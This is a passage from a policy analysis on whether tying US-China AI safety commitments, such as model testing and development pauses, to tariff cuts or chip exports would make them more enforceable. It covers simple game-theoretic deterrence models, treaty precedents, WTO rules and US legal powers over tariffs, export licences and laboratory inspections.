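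## Does tying a safety commitment to trade make it stronger or weaker?

Tying a safety commitment to trade strengthens it if the other government is likely to detect cheating and willing to withdraw the trade benefit. The link can also weaken the commitment, because a trade dispute unrelated to AI could end the safety cooperation. AI chips are a riskier reward than tariff cuts, since a government that breaks its promise can keep using the chips it already has.

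### The basic bargain

Suppose two governments promise to test their frontier models before release, and each gives the other a tariff cut. Every year, each government gains S from the safety cooperation and T from the trade terms. A government could gain an extra G that year by secretly skipping the tests. The other government would detect this with probability p, and if it did, both kinds of cooperation would end for good.

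Governments usually value a benefit today more than the same benefit later. The discount factor d measures by how much. If d is 0.95, one unit next year is worth 0.95 units today, and one unit the year after is worth 0.95², or about 0.90. Losing S + T in every future year therefore costs

(S + T) × (d + d² + d³ + …) = (S + T) × d / (1 − d)

Cheating for one year brings G for certain and this loss with probability p, so compliance pays when

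G ≤ (S + T) × d × p / (1 − d)

The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat every year until someone notices, because the risk and the gain are the same each year.

With d at 0.95, the fraction d / (1 − d) equals 19. The table sets S at 1 and G at 4.

| Trade value (T) | Chance of detection (p) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the pact hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.9 | No |
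| 1.5 | 10% | 4.75 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 5% | 2.4 | No |
| 3.3 | 5% | 4.1 | Yes |
| 20.1 | 1% | 4.0 | Barely |

Trade terms worth 1.5 times as much as the safety cooperation would make the pact hold if inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheater, but not if they had a 5 per cent chance. At 1 per cent, trade would have to be worth about 20 times as much. Trade increases the penalty for cheating but cannot replace inspections, because no amount of trade would be enough if detection were impossible. If the chance of detection were just over 21 per cent, the pact would hold without any trade terms.

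The length of the penalty matters too. Few governments would withdraw a tariff cut forever. If both benefits stopped for only four years, the expected loss in the second row would fall from 4.75 to about 0.9. To deter cheating, the suspension would have to last 36 years or, if it stayed at four, inspectors would need about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a violation.

### What the simple model leaves out

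In this model, inspectors never accuse a government that has kept its promise. If they wrongly accused a complying government in 1 per cent of years, the expected loss from cheating in the second row would fall to 3.6, and the pact would fail. Cheating would add only nine percentage points to the risk of punishment, and the pact itself would be worth less because a mistake could end it. Tests of AI models can produce far more false alarms. In the earlier example of a 200-task test, an AI model that complied failed about 20 per cent of the time.

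The model also assumes that the injured government always carries out its threat, although restoring a tariff raises costs for its own importers. If a cheater sees only a 50 per cent chance of losing the trade benefit after detection, its expected loss is 3.3, which is less than it gains by cheating. In this example, the threat deters cheating only if the cheater puts that chance at 74 per cent or more. The United States has not penalized China for missing the Phase One purchase targets, so officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt a similar threat.

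Governments may also need the threat of trade retaliation to enforce their trade agreements, as Limão (2002) argues in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*. Suppose a country would lose 10 units if trade cooperation collapsed, and could gain 8 by raising its tariffs. It keeps its tariffs low because the loss would exceed the gain by 2. Now the two governments link trade to a safety pact that is worth 1 unit to the country, but that it could break for a gain of 4. If it broke both promises at once, it would gain 12 and lose 11, so it would be better off breaking them. The governments could prevent this by agreeing on smaller tariff cuts, which they would be less tempted to break, but tariffs would then be higher than they were without the link.

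Limão expects that linking two unrelated policies, like car tariffs and whaling rules, will shift enforcement from one agreement to the other. Linkage can strengthen both agreements if the policies are "strategic complements", meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. In his model of tariffs and environmental taxes, this is true only if the harm crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports have weak lobbies.

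AI accidents could cross borders, but tariffs on toys and farm goods have little to do with testing AI models. Linking tariffs to testing would probably shift enforcement from trade to safety without increasing the total. Chip exports are more closely related to AI safety, but Limão's model does not cover export controls.

A different argument for linkage applies when two countries want different things. The United States might care most about safety commitments and China about chips, so neither issue alone would give both sides enough reason to cooperate. Limão discusses earlier work showing that a link can then make cooperation possible on both issues. He objects that this result holds only if the countries would not cooperate on either issue without the link, which is rarely true of trade. The US-China tariff truce supports his objection because it has no AI condition.

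### How a link can weaken a pact that works

Linking a safety commitment to trade also exposes it to trade disputes. Suppose safety cooperation is worth 2.5 a year, cheating brings a gain of 4, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The expected loss from cheating is 4.75, so the pact holds without trade terms. Adding trade terms worth 1.5 a year would raise the expected loss to 7.6. But if the link also creates a 5 per cent chance each year that an unrelated trade dispute will end the whole pact, the expected loss is only 3.7, which is less than the gain from cheating, and the pact fails.

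Tying a safety commitment to trade exposes it to trade disputes. The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain in 2025 because it was unhappy with their trade talks. Limão describes an older case from the World Trade Organization, whose members can enforce intellectual property rules with trade penalties. Ecuador won permission to suspend some of its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for the EU's policy on bananas. If an AI agreement allowed the same kind of retaliation, a government could suspend safety inspections over a dispute about soybeans.

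### Evidence from past negotiations

Historical evidence suggests that linkage helps governments reach agreements. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945. The failures are needed because a study of signed treaties alone can't show whether trade terms helped get them signed. Offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely, by 36 percentage points in an early version of the analysis.

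Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, found that trade provisions made alliance commitments more credible even for buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Allies often have good reason to abandon a buffer state because it is likely to be invaded.

Linkage can also change domestic politics. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined US farm trade negotiations with Japan and the EU from 1970 to 1999. She argues that adding other issues helps overcome domestic opposition by raising the stakes, and that international institutions make the link more credible. In an AI agreement, for example, farmers who wanted to keep a Chinese tariff cut might press Washington to ensure that US developers ran the required tests.

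This evidence is stronger on whether countries sign agreements than on whether they keep promises that are hard to check. Other countries can see whether an ally sends troops or a government lowers its farm tariffs, but an untested AI model may stay hidden. Allies also usually have a common enemy. Cambodia's quota bonus is a better precedent for linking trade to inspections, but Cambodia was not a rival of the United States.

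### Gan's model of a pact with a time limit

The chance of detection may change over the life of an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pact in which two countries stop developing more capable AI for 36 months but continue safety research. One country is six months ahead of the other. Gan asks how long both would keep to the pact if either could resume development in secret.

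At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and this source of progress disappears as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

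Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If the other country detects cheating in time, it resumes development, and the cheater gets only the 1.0. Let q be the chance of this. Cheating and complying are equally attractive when

1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) = 2.5

so q must be at least 32 per cent. As the time needed to catch up gets shorter, inspectors have to work faster to reach this figure, and monitoring costs more. Gan puts the cost to each country at 0.86 units at the start and 1.46 after 18 months. Neither country would pay more than 1.5, because that is all it gains from the pact compared with a race. The cost reaches this limit after 18.9 months.

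The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which the pact can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

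Matched safety research helps because it makes the pact safer, so both countries have more to lose by breaking it. After 31.8 months, too little of the pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before both countries are due to restart, so the figure does not mark a breakdown.

These months are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. He also assumes that inspectors never report a violation that did not happen. The general result, that a pause becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows, is more reliable than any of the dates.

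Gan's model does not include trade, but a simple extension shows what trade could add. Suppose the pact also gives each country trade benefits worth 0.5, which it would not get otherwise and would lose if the other caught it cheating. The required chance of detection falls from 32 to 26 per cent, so inspectors would still be essential but their task would be easier. The most each country would spend on monitoring rises from 1.5 to 2.0. The pact could then last for the full 31.8 months, as it would if monitoring cost half as much.

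A trade penalty could also be more credible than the threat to resume development. Gan's payoffs assume fairly mild risks, but in the underlying scenario a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of danger, the leader would rather let the follower catch up than race against it, so its threat to resume development only becomes credible after six months of safety research. Restoring a tariff does not make AI more dangerous, so a government could credibly threaten it from the first day. But the tariff alone would not stop the other country from finishing its secret programme.

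### The case for trading chips for safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an AI agreement based on access to chips. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the group, and most states willing to accept its terms could join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep outsiders from obtaining dangerous models or the hardware to build them. International experts and other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

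The threat of expulsion would be serious for most countries, because the United States and its allies provide more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. He also points out that China is trying to build its own chip industry, which would make expulsion less damaging to it. The plan works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that saw a company as vital to national security might regulate it leniently.

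The United States could also attach conditions to chip exports without creating a new organization. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting each company in certain less trusted countries import up to 200 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips have certified security features, such as location checks. The Commerce Department could revoke a certificate if the features stopped working. The proposal would amend a licence exception from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, but the idea does not depend on that rule.

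An earlier export rule suggests that companies respond to such incentives. In 2016 the United States exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough, and all the major US cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard. But AI safety is harder to specify than encryption, and the chip proposal sets only a security condition. To turn it into a safety commitment, the Commerce Department would have to offer the higher limit to buyers that test their models.

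The United States could offer China reassurance instead of chips. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Trump's preference for deals based on interests rather than shared values could make an AI agreement possible. They want the two countries to make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking computing power. The United States would also assure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine China's government. This avoids the problem of handing over chips, but a promise about intentions is even harder to verify than a promise to test.

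### The case for keeping safety separate

Many specialists on US-China relations oppose offering China trade concessions in return for safety commitments. Singer says the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any quid pro quo, such as offering China better chips if it restricts its open-weight models. They prefer "parallel" action, in which the two countries share what they know about risks and each takes precautions for its own reasons.

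Parallel action makes sense for precautions that a country would want anyway. If testing a model protects a country's own hospitals and banks from attack, and this benefit outweighs the harm from delay, the country gains nothing by cheating, so G in the simple model is zero or negative and the pact needs no penalty. Demanding a reward for such tests could do harm, because a government might stop testing when the reward ended. But parallel action would not be enough for a promise that requires a country to give up its competitive position, such as holding back a profitable model.

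The two sides also disagree about how much leverage chips provide. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Beijing can approve chip imports selectively or make buyers purchase Chinese chips as well, so it may value an offer of more US chips less than Washington expects.

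*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, uses three conditions from the economic-statecraft scholar William Norris to explain why US pressure on China has had little effect. The country under pressure must need the trade more than the other side does, it must have no easy substitute, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. The essay argues that US tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, since it controls about 70 per cent of the global supply, and it saw the demand as one for permanent dependence on the United States.

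The conditions look more favourable for a limited AI agreement. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as US companies have. If that is roughly right, China now has no good substitute for US chips. A duty to test models would also be a far smaller demand than giving up self-sufficiency. The leverage might therefore be enough to get tests, but probably not a long pause.

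McGuire would use this leverage differently. Before the May 2026 summit, he recommended talks limited to safety, combined with export controls tight enough to extend the US lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would not keep to an agreement now, and that nobody could verify one. He expects that a much wider lead would make Beijing want limits on US AI and fear reprisals if it cheats. This is also a form of linkage, but it relies on pressure instead of reward and postpones the bargain.

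Gan's model supports only part of this strategy. If export controls slowed the follower's own research by a quarter, it would need 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12, which would give inspectors more time. But in this model, a country that expects to do badly in a race also gains less from the pact, because the pact preserves the same balance of power. If the leader would win 60 per cent of the control over AI instead of half, the pact could last only 2.9 months instead of 18.9. A wider lead might therefore persuade China to negotiate but give it less reason to comply.

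Allies may also be less willing to enforce export controls if Washington trades relief from them for safety commitments. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that the United States historically justified the controls by genuine security concerns and never treated them as bargaining chips. The 25 per cent charge on H200 sales has already weakened that principle, so a safety deal would not be the first exception.

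### What China appears to want

Most accounts of the 2024 talks in Geneva come from the American side. McGuire, who worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, says Chinese diplomats used the meeting to complain about chip controls. Singer also thinks their motive was to get the controls lifted. This suggests Beijing would welcome talks about chips and safety together, at least if they led to fewer controls.

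Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites an op-ed in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Neither is official policy, but both suggest that Beijing would be suspicious of a deal in which Washington decided every year whether China had behaved well enough to receive chips.

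Geopolitechs offers a less confrontational reading of the 2024 talks. China seemed to treat the AI dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the US treated it as a specialized channel for managing risk. On this view, China might accept progress on AI and trade together as a gesture of goodwill, but resist a clause that made one legally depend on the other. Tariff cuts would be easier to present as an exchange between equals, because China could also withdraw its own cuts.

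### Can a government take the reward back?

The most common objection to trading chips for safety is that a government can restore a tariff but cannot take back chips it has exported. O'Keefe worries that a badly designed reward in his own plan could likewise let a state leave the agreement and keep the computing power.

The objection is weaker than it looks if only the economic loss matters. A country that buys 100,000 AI chips a year, each lasting five years, has 500,000 in use. If the seller stops deliveries, the country still has 400,000 chips after one year and 200,000 after three. The loss builds up slowly, but with a discount factor of 0.95, it is still about 90 per cent as large as the loss from immediately losing an equally valuable tariff cut. Because newer chips are much better, a country stuck with old ones might fall behind even sooner.

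Timing matters much more for safety. The 400,000 chips left after a year would be enough for 12 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, if each chip matched Nvidia's H100 and each run took 90 days. A cut-off that takes five years to work does little to stop a dangerous model that can be trained in three months. Restoring a tariff would not stop the training either, but the earlier tariff cut would not have supplied the hardware for it.

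Chips also make cheating more attractive. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving a rival chips in exchange for safety commitments would therefore make the pact harder to enforce with every delivery. This is a better reason to reject a "chips for safety" deal with China than the difficulty of recalling the chips.

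The seller could instead rent out the computing power. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes subsidized access to finished AI models and reserved capacity for running them. A government could end either within hours, and the hardware would never leave its control. But the buyer would know it could lose access over an unrelated dispute, and China, which wants to be self-sufficient, would probably refuse to depend on rented access. The US chip rule of November 2026 also restricts large-scale rentals to Chinese companies.

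Engineers could also design chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence to work at full speed. rebuilding.tech suggests this and other security features but rules out relying on them in China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them. Conditional chip sales are therefore better suited to partners such as the Gulf states, while tariff cuts on ordinary goods are the safer reward between rivals.

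### Designing the trade consequence

Governments can make a tariff cut conditional in several ways. The comparison below uses the earlier example of a ten-point cut on $10 billion of goods, which saves importers $1 billion a year.

| Design | What happens after a breach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged cuts | The next cut does not take place | Little is at risk while the inspections are still new | The violator keeps the earlier cuts |
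| Expiring terms | The benefit ends on a fixed date unless both sides renew it | Nobody has to prove a breach | Either side can refuse for unrelated reasons |
| Snapback | The old tariff returns at once | Fast and predictable | Someone has to decide that a breach took place |

With staged cuts, the governments might lower the tariff by two points a year for five years, each time after a successful review. A country that broke its promise after the second cut would forgo the remaining $600 million a year but keep $400 million a year. After the fifth cut, no further cuts would be left to withhold. Staging therefore works best at the beginning, when the two sides are still learning whether the inspections are reliable. Each cut could also depend on a new form of access, such as the first visit to a data centre.

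Expiring terms keep the whole benefit at stake and put the burden on the country that wants to continue. The G42 approval, for example, lapses in April 2027 unless the company meets certain conditions. But if the terms are too short, companies will not base investments on tariff relief that may end within months. If they are too long, the review may come too late. In Gan's baseline, the pact could still hold at an 18-month review but not at a 24-month one.

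A snapback clause is the fastest response to a clear breach, but it makes false alarms expensive. The governments could limit the damage by having importers pay the higher duty into a separate account while experts checked the finding. A 60-day check would hold about $164 million, which importers would get back if the accusation proved wrong. This would resemble the suspended customs calculations in the Mexican labour cases.

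Two governments could combine these designs, starting with staged cuts and moving to terms that expire every 18 months once the full cut is in place. They could use snapback throughout for breaches that are hard to dispute, such as a missing test report or a refusal to admit inspectors. A worrying test score would first lead to more tests.

The penalty should also be small enough that a government would be willing to impose it. If a cheater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a $1 billion penalty, the expected cost of cheating is $200 million. A $300 million penalty with a 90 per cent chance raises that to $270 million, and it would do less harm to importers in the country imposing it.

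Finally, the parties could exempt the most urgent safety cooperation from the penalty. It would be reckless to close a channel for warning each other of AI accidents just after discovering an untested model. But the violator would then lose only the trade terms, so those terms would have to be worth more. In the first example, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, they would have to be worth at least 2.1 a year instead of 1.1.

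## Would trade law and domestic law allow it?

Suppose the United States cut its tariffs on a list of Chinese goods by ten percentage points for as long as China passed agreed AI safety checks. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably forbid this, but other countries currently have little means of enforcing them against the United States. US law is a greater obstacle. The President could make the cut without Congress only if it reduced tariffs that the executive branch had imposed, and inspectors would need an act of Congress to enter a private laboratory against its owner's wishes.

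### Why the most-favoured-nation rule stands in the way

The most-favoured-nation rule extends any tariff advantage for one member's goods "immediately and unconditionally" to similar goods from all the others. Whether the clause breaks this rule depends on the starting tariff. If the tariff were 20 per cent on Chinese goods and 10 per cent on everyone else's, a ten-point cut for China would only end the discrimination against it.

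Tariffs on other countries' goods are no longer so much lower than those on Chinese goods. In November 2026 the United States proposed new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China, 18 per cent on Thailand and 35 per cent on Vietnam, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*. A ten-point cut would lower the Chinese rate to 10 per cent. An importer would then pay more duty on a Thai lamp than on the same lamp from China, and Thailand would have a strong complaint.

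Offering the tariff cut to every country that passed the checks would strengthen the legal case, but probably not enough. In 1952 a panel under GATT, the WTO's forerunner, examined a Belgian levy on imports bought by public bodies. Belgium exempted goods from countries whose family-allowance systems resembled its own, and the panel found this inconsistent with the most-favoured-nation rule. A country's AI policy, like its family allowances, is unrelated to goods such as the lamps it exports.

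### Exceptions that might cover the clause

WTO members may favour each other through a free-trade agreement if it removes tariffs on "substantially all the trade" between them. Members have never agreed on a percentage, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that the phrase means considerably more than some of the trade. A partial cut on $10 billion of Chinese goods would not qualify. The United States and South Korea already have a free-trade agreement and could more easily add an AI chapter to it.

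WTO rules let rich countries charge developing countries lower tariffs. The European Union once gave extra tariff cuts to 12 countries that were fighting the drug trade, and India challenged the cuts in *EC-Tariff Preferences*. In 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a rich country may treat developing countries differently from one another, but only in response to a development, financial or trade need, and on terms open to every country with the same need. The EU lost because its list was closed and had no criteria for joining. An AI preference would therefore need published criteria, and it would have to serve a need of the country receiving it, so a rich country could not justify the preference solely by its fear of that country's AI models.

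**General exceptions.** A government may break the usual trade rules for certain purposes, such as protecting human life or conserving natural resources, if it does not discriminate unjustifiably. In *Shrimp-Turtle*, the United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but objected to how the United States had applied it. US officials had demanded essentially the same methods that American boats used, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and rejected applicants without a hearing or written reasons. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

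An AI agreement could meet these procedural requirements by accepting different tests that work equally well and letting any country apply. It would be harder to show a connection between the goods and the danger, because lamps do not make AI models unsafe in the way that shrimp fishing killed turtles. In the drug case, the panel rejected the EU's argument that its tariff cuts were necessary to protect Europeans' health. A ban on untested AI products would have a better chance of being upheld than a tariff on unrelated goods.

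**The security exception.** A WTO member may take action that it considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In *Russia-Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel ruled in 2019 that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It also required Russia to identify its security interests in good faith and show that the limits were plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had badly deteriorated.

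The United States insists that each government may judge its own security needs, but WTO panels rejected that view in several cases in 2022. To defend the test clause, the United States would have to argue that charging Thailand more than China protects American security. Controls on AI chips fit the security exception much better because the chips have military uses.

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers encourages members to accept each other's product tests if the tests are as reliable as their own. The WTO's rules on services also let members recognize foreign tests, provided other countries have a chance to negotiate similar terms. Both would support faster approval for a tested AI product, but neither allows a lower tariff on a different product.

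Finally, three-quarters of WTO members can waive a rule. In 2003 the WTO granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to stop rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. The waiver let participating governments ban rough diamonds from countries outside the scheme. It is a useful precedent for a trade ban on uncertified AI products, although members might be less willing to approve a private bargain between the two largest economies.

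### What happens if a country ignores the WTO

A WTO panel can still rule that a tariff is illegal, but the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. The dispute then stops, and the winner cannot get WTO permission to retaliate. Lester explains in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that this makes WTO obligations extremely difficult to enforce. On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members to appoint new judges, the 98th time it had blocked appointments (Kanth 2026, in *Trade*). Lari-Williams writes in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that a WTO ministerial conference in March had reduced reform of the system to a "footnote".

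Some members have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration instead. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) examines this arrangement. The EU and China take part, but the United States does not, so an EU-China agreement with the same clause would carry a real risk of an enforceable ruling. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that panels still treat the Appellate Body's decisions as authoritative, which is why the older cases matter.

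For the United States, the remaining risk is retaliation without WTO approval. EU law has allowed such retaliation since 2021 if the other side blocks a WTO case by appealing. But a government that has not retaliated against much larger US tariffs would be unlikely to retaliate over a tariff cut for Chinese lamps.

### The tariff powers that remain in US law

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the President cannot impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Trump had used for most of his country-wide tariffs. The act lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The majority held that this does not include taxing them, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and the act never mentions tariffs.

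The President can still use IEEPA to block imports. In August the US trade court also let him use it to end duty-free treatment of low-value parcels, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. After a breach of an AI agreement, he could therefore probably use IEEPA to ban some Chinese goods but not to put tariffs on them.

Congress has delegated narrower tariff powers in other laws. The table is based on the Supreme Court's opinion and definitions in The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026).

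| Law | What officials must find | Limit | Use in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122 | A serious balance-of-payments deficit | 15 per cent for 150 days | Almost none |
| Section 201 | Rising imports are harming a US industry | 50 per cent, falling after a year | Almost none |
| Section 232 | Imports threaten national security | No fixed maximum | Tariffs on chips and other AI hardware |
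| Section 301 | An unfair foreign practice burdens US commerce | No fixed maximum | The best fit, especially if the AI promises are part of a trade agreement |
| Section 338 | A country discriminates against US commerce | 50 per cent | Only if it treats US companies worse than others |

Section 301 has become the main replacement for the emergency tariffs. Trump first used Section 122 for a 10 per cent worldwide tariff. When that tariff expired in July 2026, he turned to Section 301 for the forced-labour tariffs on 60 economies. The November 2026 proposals, which target excess manufacturing capacity, also rely on Section 301.

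These proposals also support the administration's "reciprocal" trade deals. It signed at least seven between January and July 2026, according to a USTR list (2026). Several deals predate the Supreme Court's ruling and relied on IEEPA for their tariff rates. Malaysia's rate would now be up to 18 per cent, or up to 25 if USTR found its commitments unsatisfactory, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). The equivalent figures for China are 20 and 40 per cent. India's rate would fall from 25 to 17 per cent if it reached an agreement.

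This is the closest existing model for a tariff that depends on AI safety, because each country knows beforehand how much its conduct could cost. Its weakness is that USTR alone would judge whether the commitments were satisfactory. The rates are not final, since hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

### Could a court strike down an AI tariff?

A tariff under Section 301 needs an investigation and a finding, and judges may examine both. Small businesses and 25 states have challenged the forced-labour tariffs in the trade court. At a hearing on 30 September, their lawyer argued that USTR had not shown how each country's practices burdened US commerce (Formosa Deportiva, *Trumps latest global tariffs face trade court challenge*). The government replied that it had analysed every country. The businesses were still pressing their case in late October (Moroses 2026, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification,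 Biz Group Tells Court*), and no ruling is known.

If the challengers win, USTR might have to show how untested Chinese models harm American commerce. That would be difficult for a model that nobody in the United States uses. USTR also could not simply attach an AI condition to the November tariffs, because its investigation concerned factories.

Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by putting the AI commitments into a trade agreement. Section 301 covers breaches of such agreements, so USTR would need to prove a missed test or a refused inspection instead of harm to a US industry. USTR can also act if a country does not properly carry out a settlement that ended a Section 301 case. But it must first hear from interested parties, so a snapback would probably take weeks.

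### What Congress must approve

The President can reduce a Section 301 tariff, but he cannot lower the ordinary rates that Congress has set. If a product carries an ordinary duty of 5 per cent and an additional duty of 20 per cent, the President could grant the ten-point cut from the additional duty. If a court struck that duty down, only the 5 per cent duty would remain, and he would have no tariff cut to offer. Congress used to let Presidents negotiate reductions in ordinary rates within limits, but that authority expired in July 2021.

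Congress would also have to approve any new free-trade agreement and pass any law requiring developers to test their models. A tariff cut by the President alone is easier to arrange, but the next President could end it just as easily. China might therefore ask for an act of Congress before letting inspectors into its laboratories.

### Export licences and the share of chip revenue

Export licences give the President much more freedom than tariffs do. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Officials need not hold a hearing, and the act exempts most of their decisions from ordinary court review. The Commerce Department would therefore not have to prove harm to US commerce before refusing chips to a buyer that did not test its models. This makes offering chips in return for safety commitments legally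 easier than offering lower tariffs, though giving chips to a rival is riskier.

Charging for a licence is more doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the tariff case, and the 2018 act bars fees for licence applications. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the port services the exporter used. The government's 15 per cent share of H20 revenue and 25 per cent charge on H200 chips also rise with the value of the sale.

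The government has a better defence for the H200 charge, because it collects the money as an import tariff. A challenger could argue that the tariff is really an export tax, since the chips enter the United States only on their way to China. No court is known to have decided the question. Nvidia and AMD need future licences, so they have little reason to sue. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid the dispute by granting or refusing licences without charging for them.

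### How inspectors could enter a private laboratory

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. A treaty cannot override it, so Congress passed a law in 1998 to let international inspectors into American chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act deals with refusals in three steps:

1. The government asks the owner for consent. If the owner agrees, inspectors need no warrant.
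2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to explain why it chose the site but does not need evidence of a crime.
3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation by another country, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

An AI law could copy this procedure. A developer that had declared a training run above the compute threshold would face routine inspections, which a judge could approve because the site was on an agreed list. Inspectors would find it much harder to enter an undeclared laboratory on a foreign government's suspicion.

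The 1998 law also lets a company seek compensation from the US government if an inspector reveals its trade secrets. The Senate approved the convention on the condition that chemical samples stay in the United States. For AI, the equivalent would be to test a model on the developer's premises and forbid inspectors to copy its weights. The trade agreement would need to permit these inspections, since many modern trade deals prohibit demands for source code. The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) allows regulators to see source code for a specific inspection.

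The provision that lets the President refuse any inspection he thinks could threaten national security would be a bad model for an AI law. If an AI law included it, China would surely claim the same power, and either government could then close its most important laboratories to inspectors. The agreement could discourage refusals by treating each one as a breach that restored the tariff.

Congress passed the implementing law about 18 months after the convention entered into force. An AI agreement should therefore delay the tariff cuts until both countries' inspection laws are in place. In the meantime, US developers could consent to inspections by contract, perhaps as a condition of doing business with the government.

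### The powers of the EU and China

The EU controls trade policy for all its members. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements, and major ones need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments, which usually decide by qualified majority. In 2017 the EU's highest court said that a partner's breach of labour or environmental promises in a trade agreement could justify suspending trade benefits. The same reasoning could apply to promises on AI safety. But each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so an agreement that covered military laboratories would probably also need the approval of national parliaments. EU officials could enforce testing of commercial models under the AI Act, whose Article 39 already provides for agreements on foreign testing bodies.

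China could act faster. The State Council, its cabinet, concludes agreements and oversees tariff changes, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the most important agreements. Regulators already require security assessments for many public AI services, and a Chinese company would have little chance of blocking an inspection in court. But foreign inspectors would need permission under laws on state secrets and data, and no independent court could force the government to grant it.
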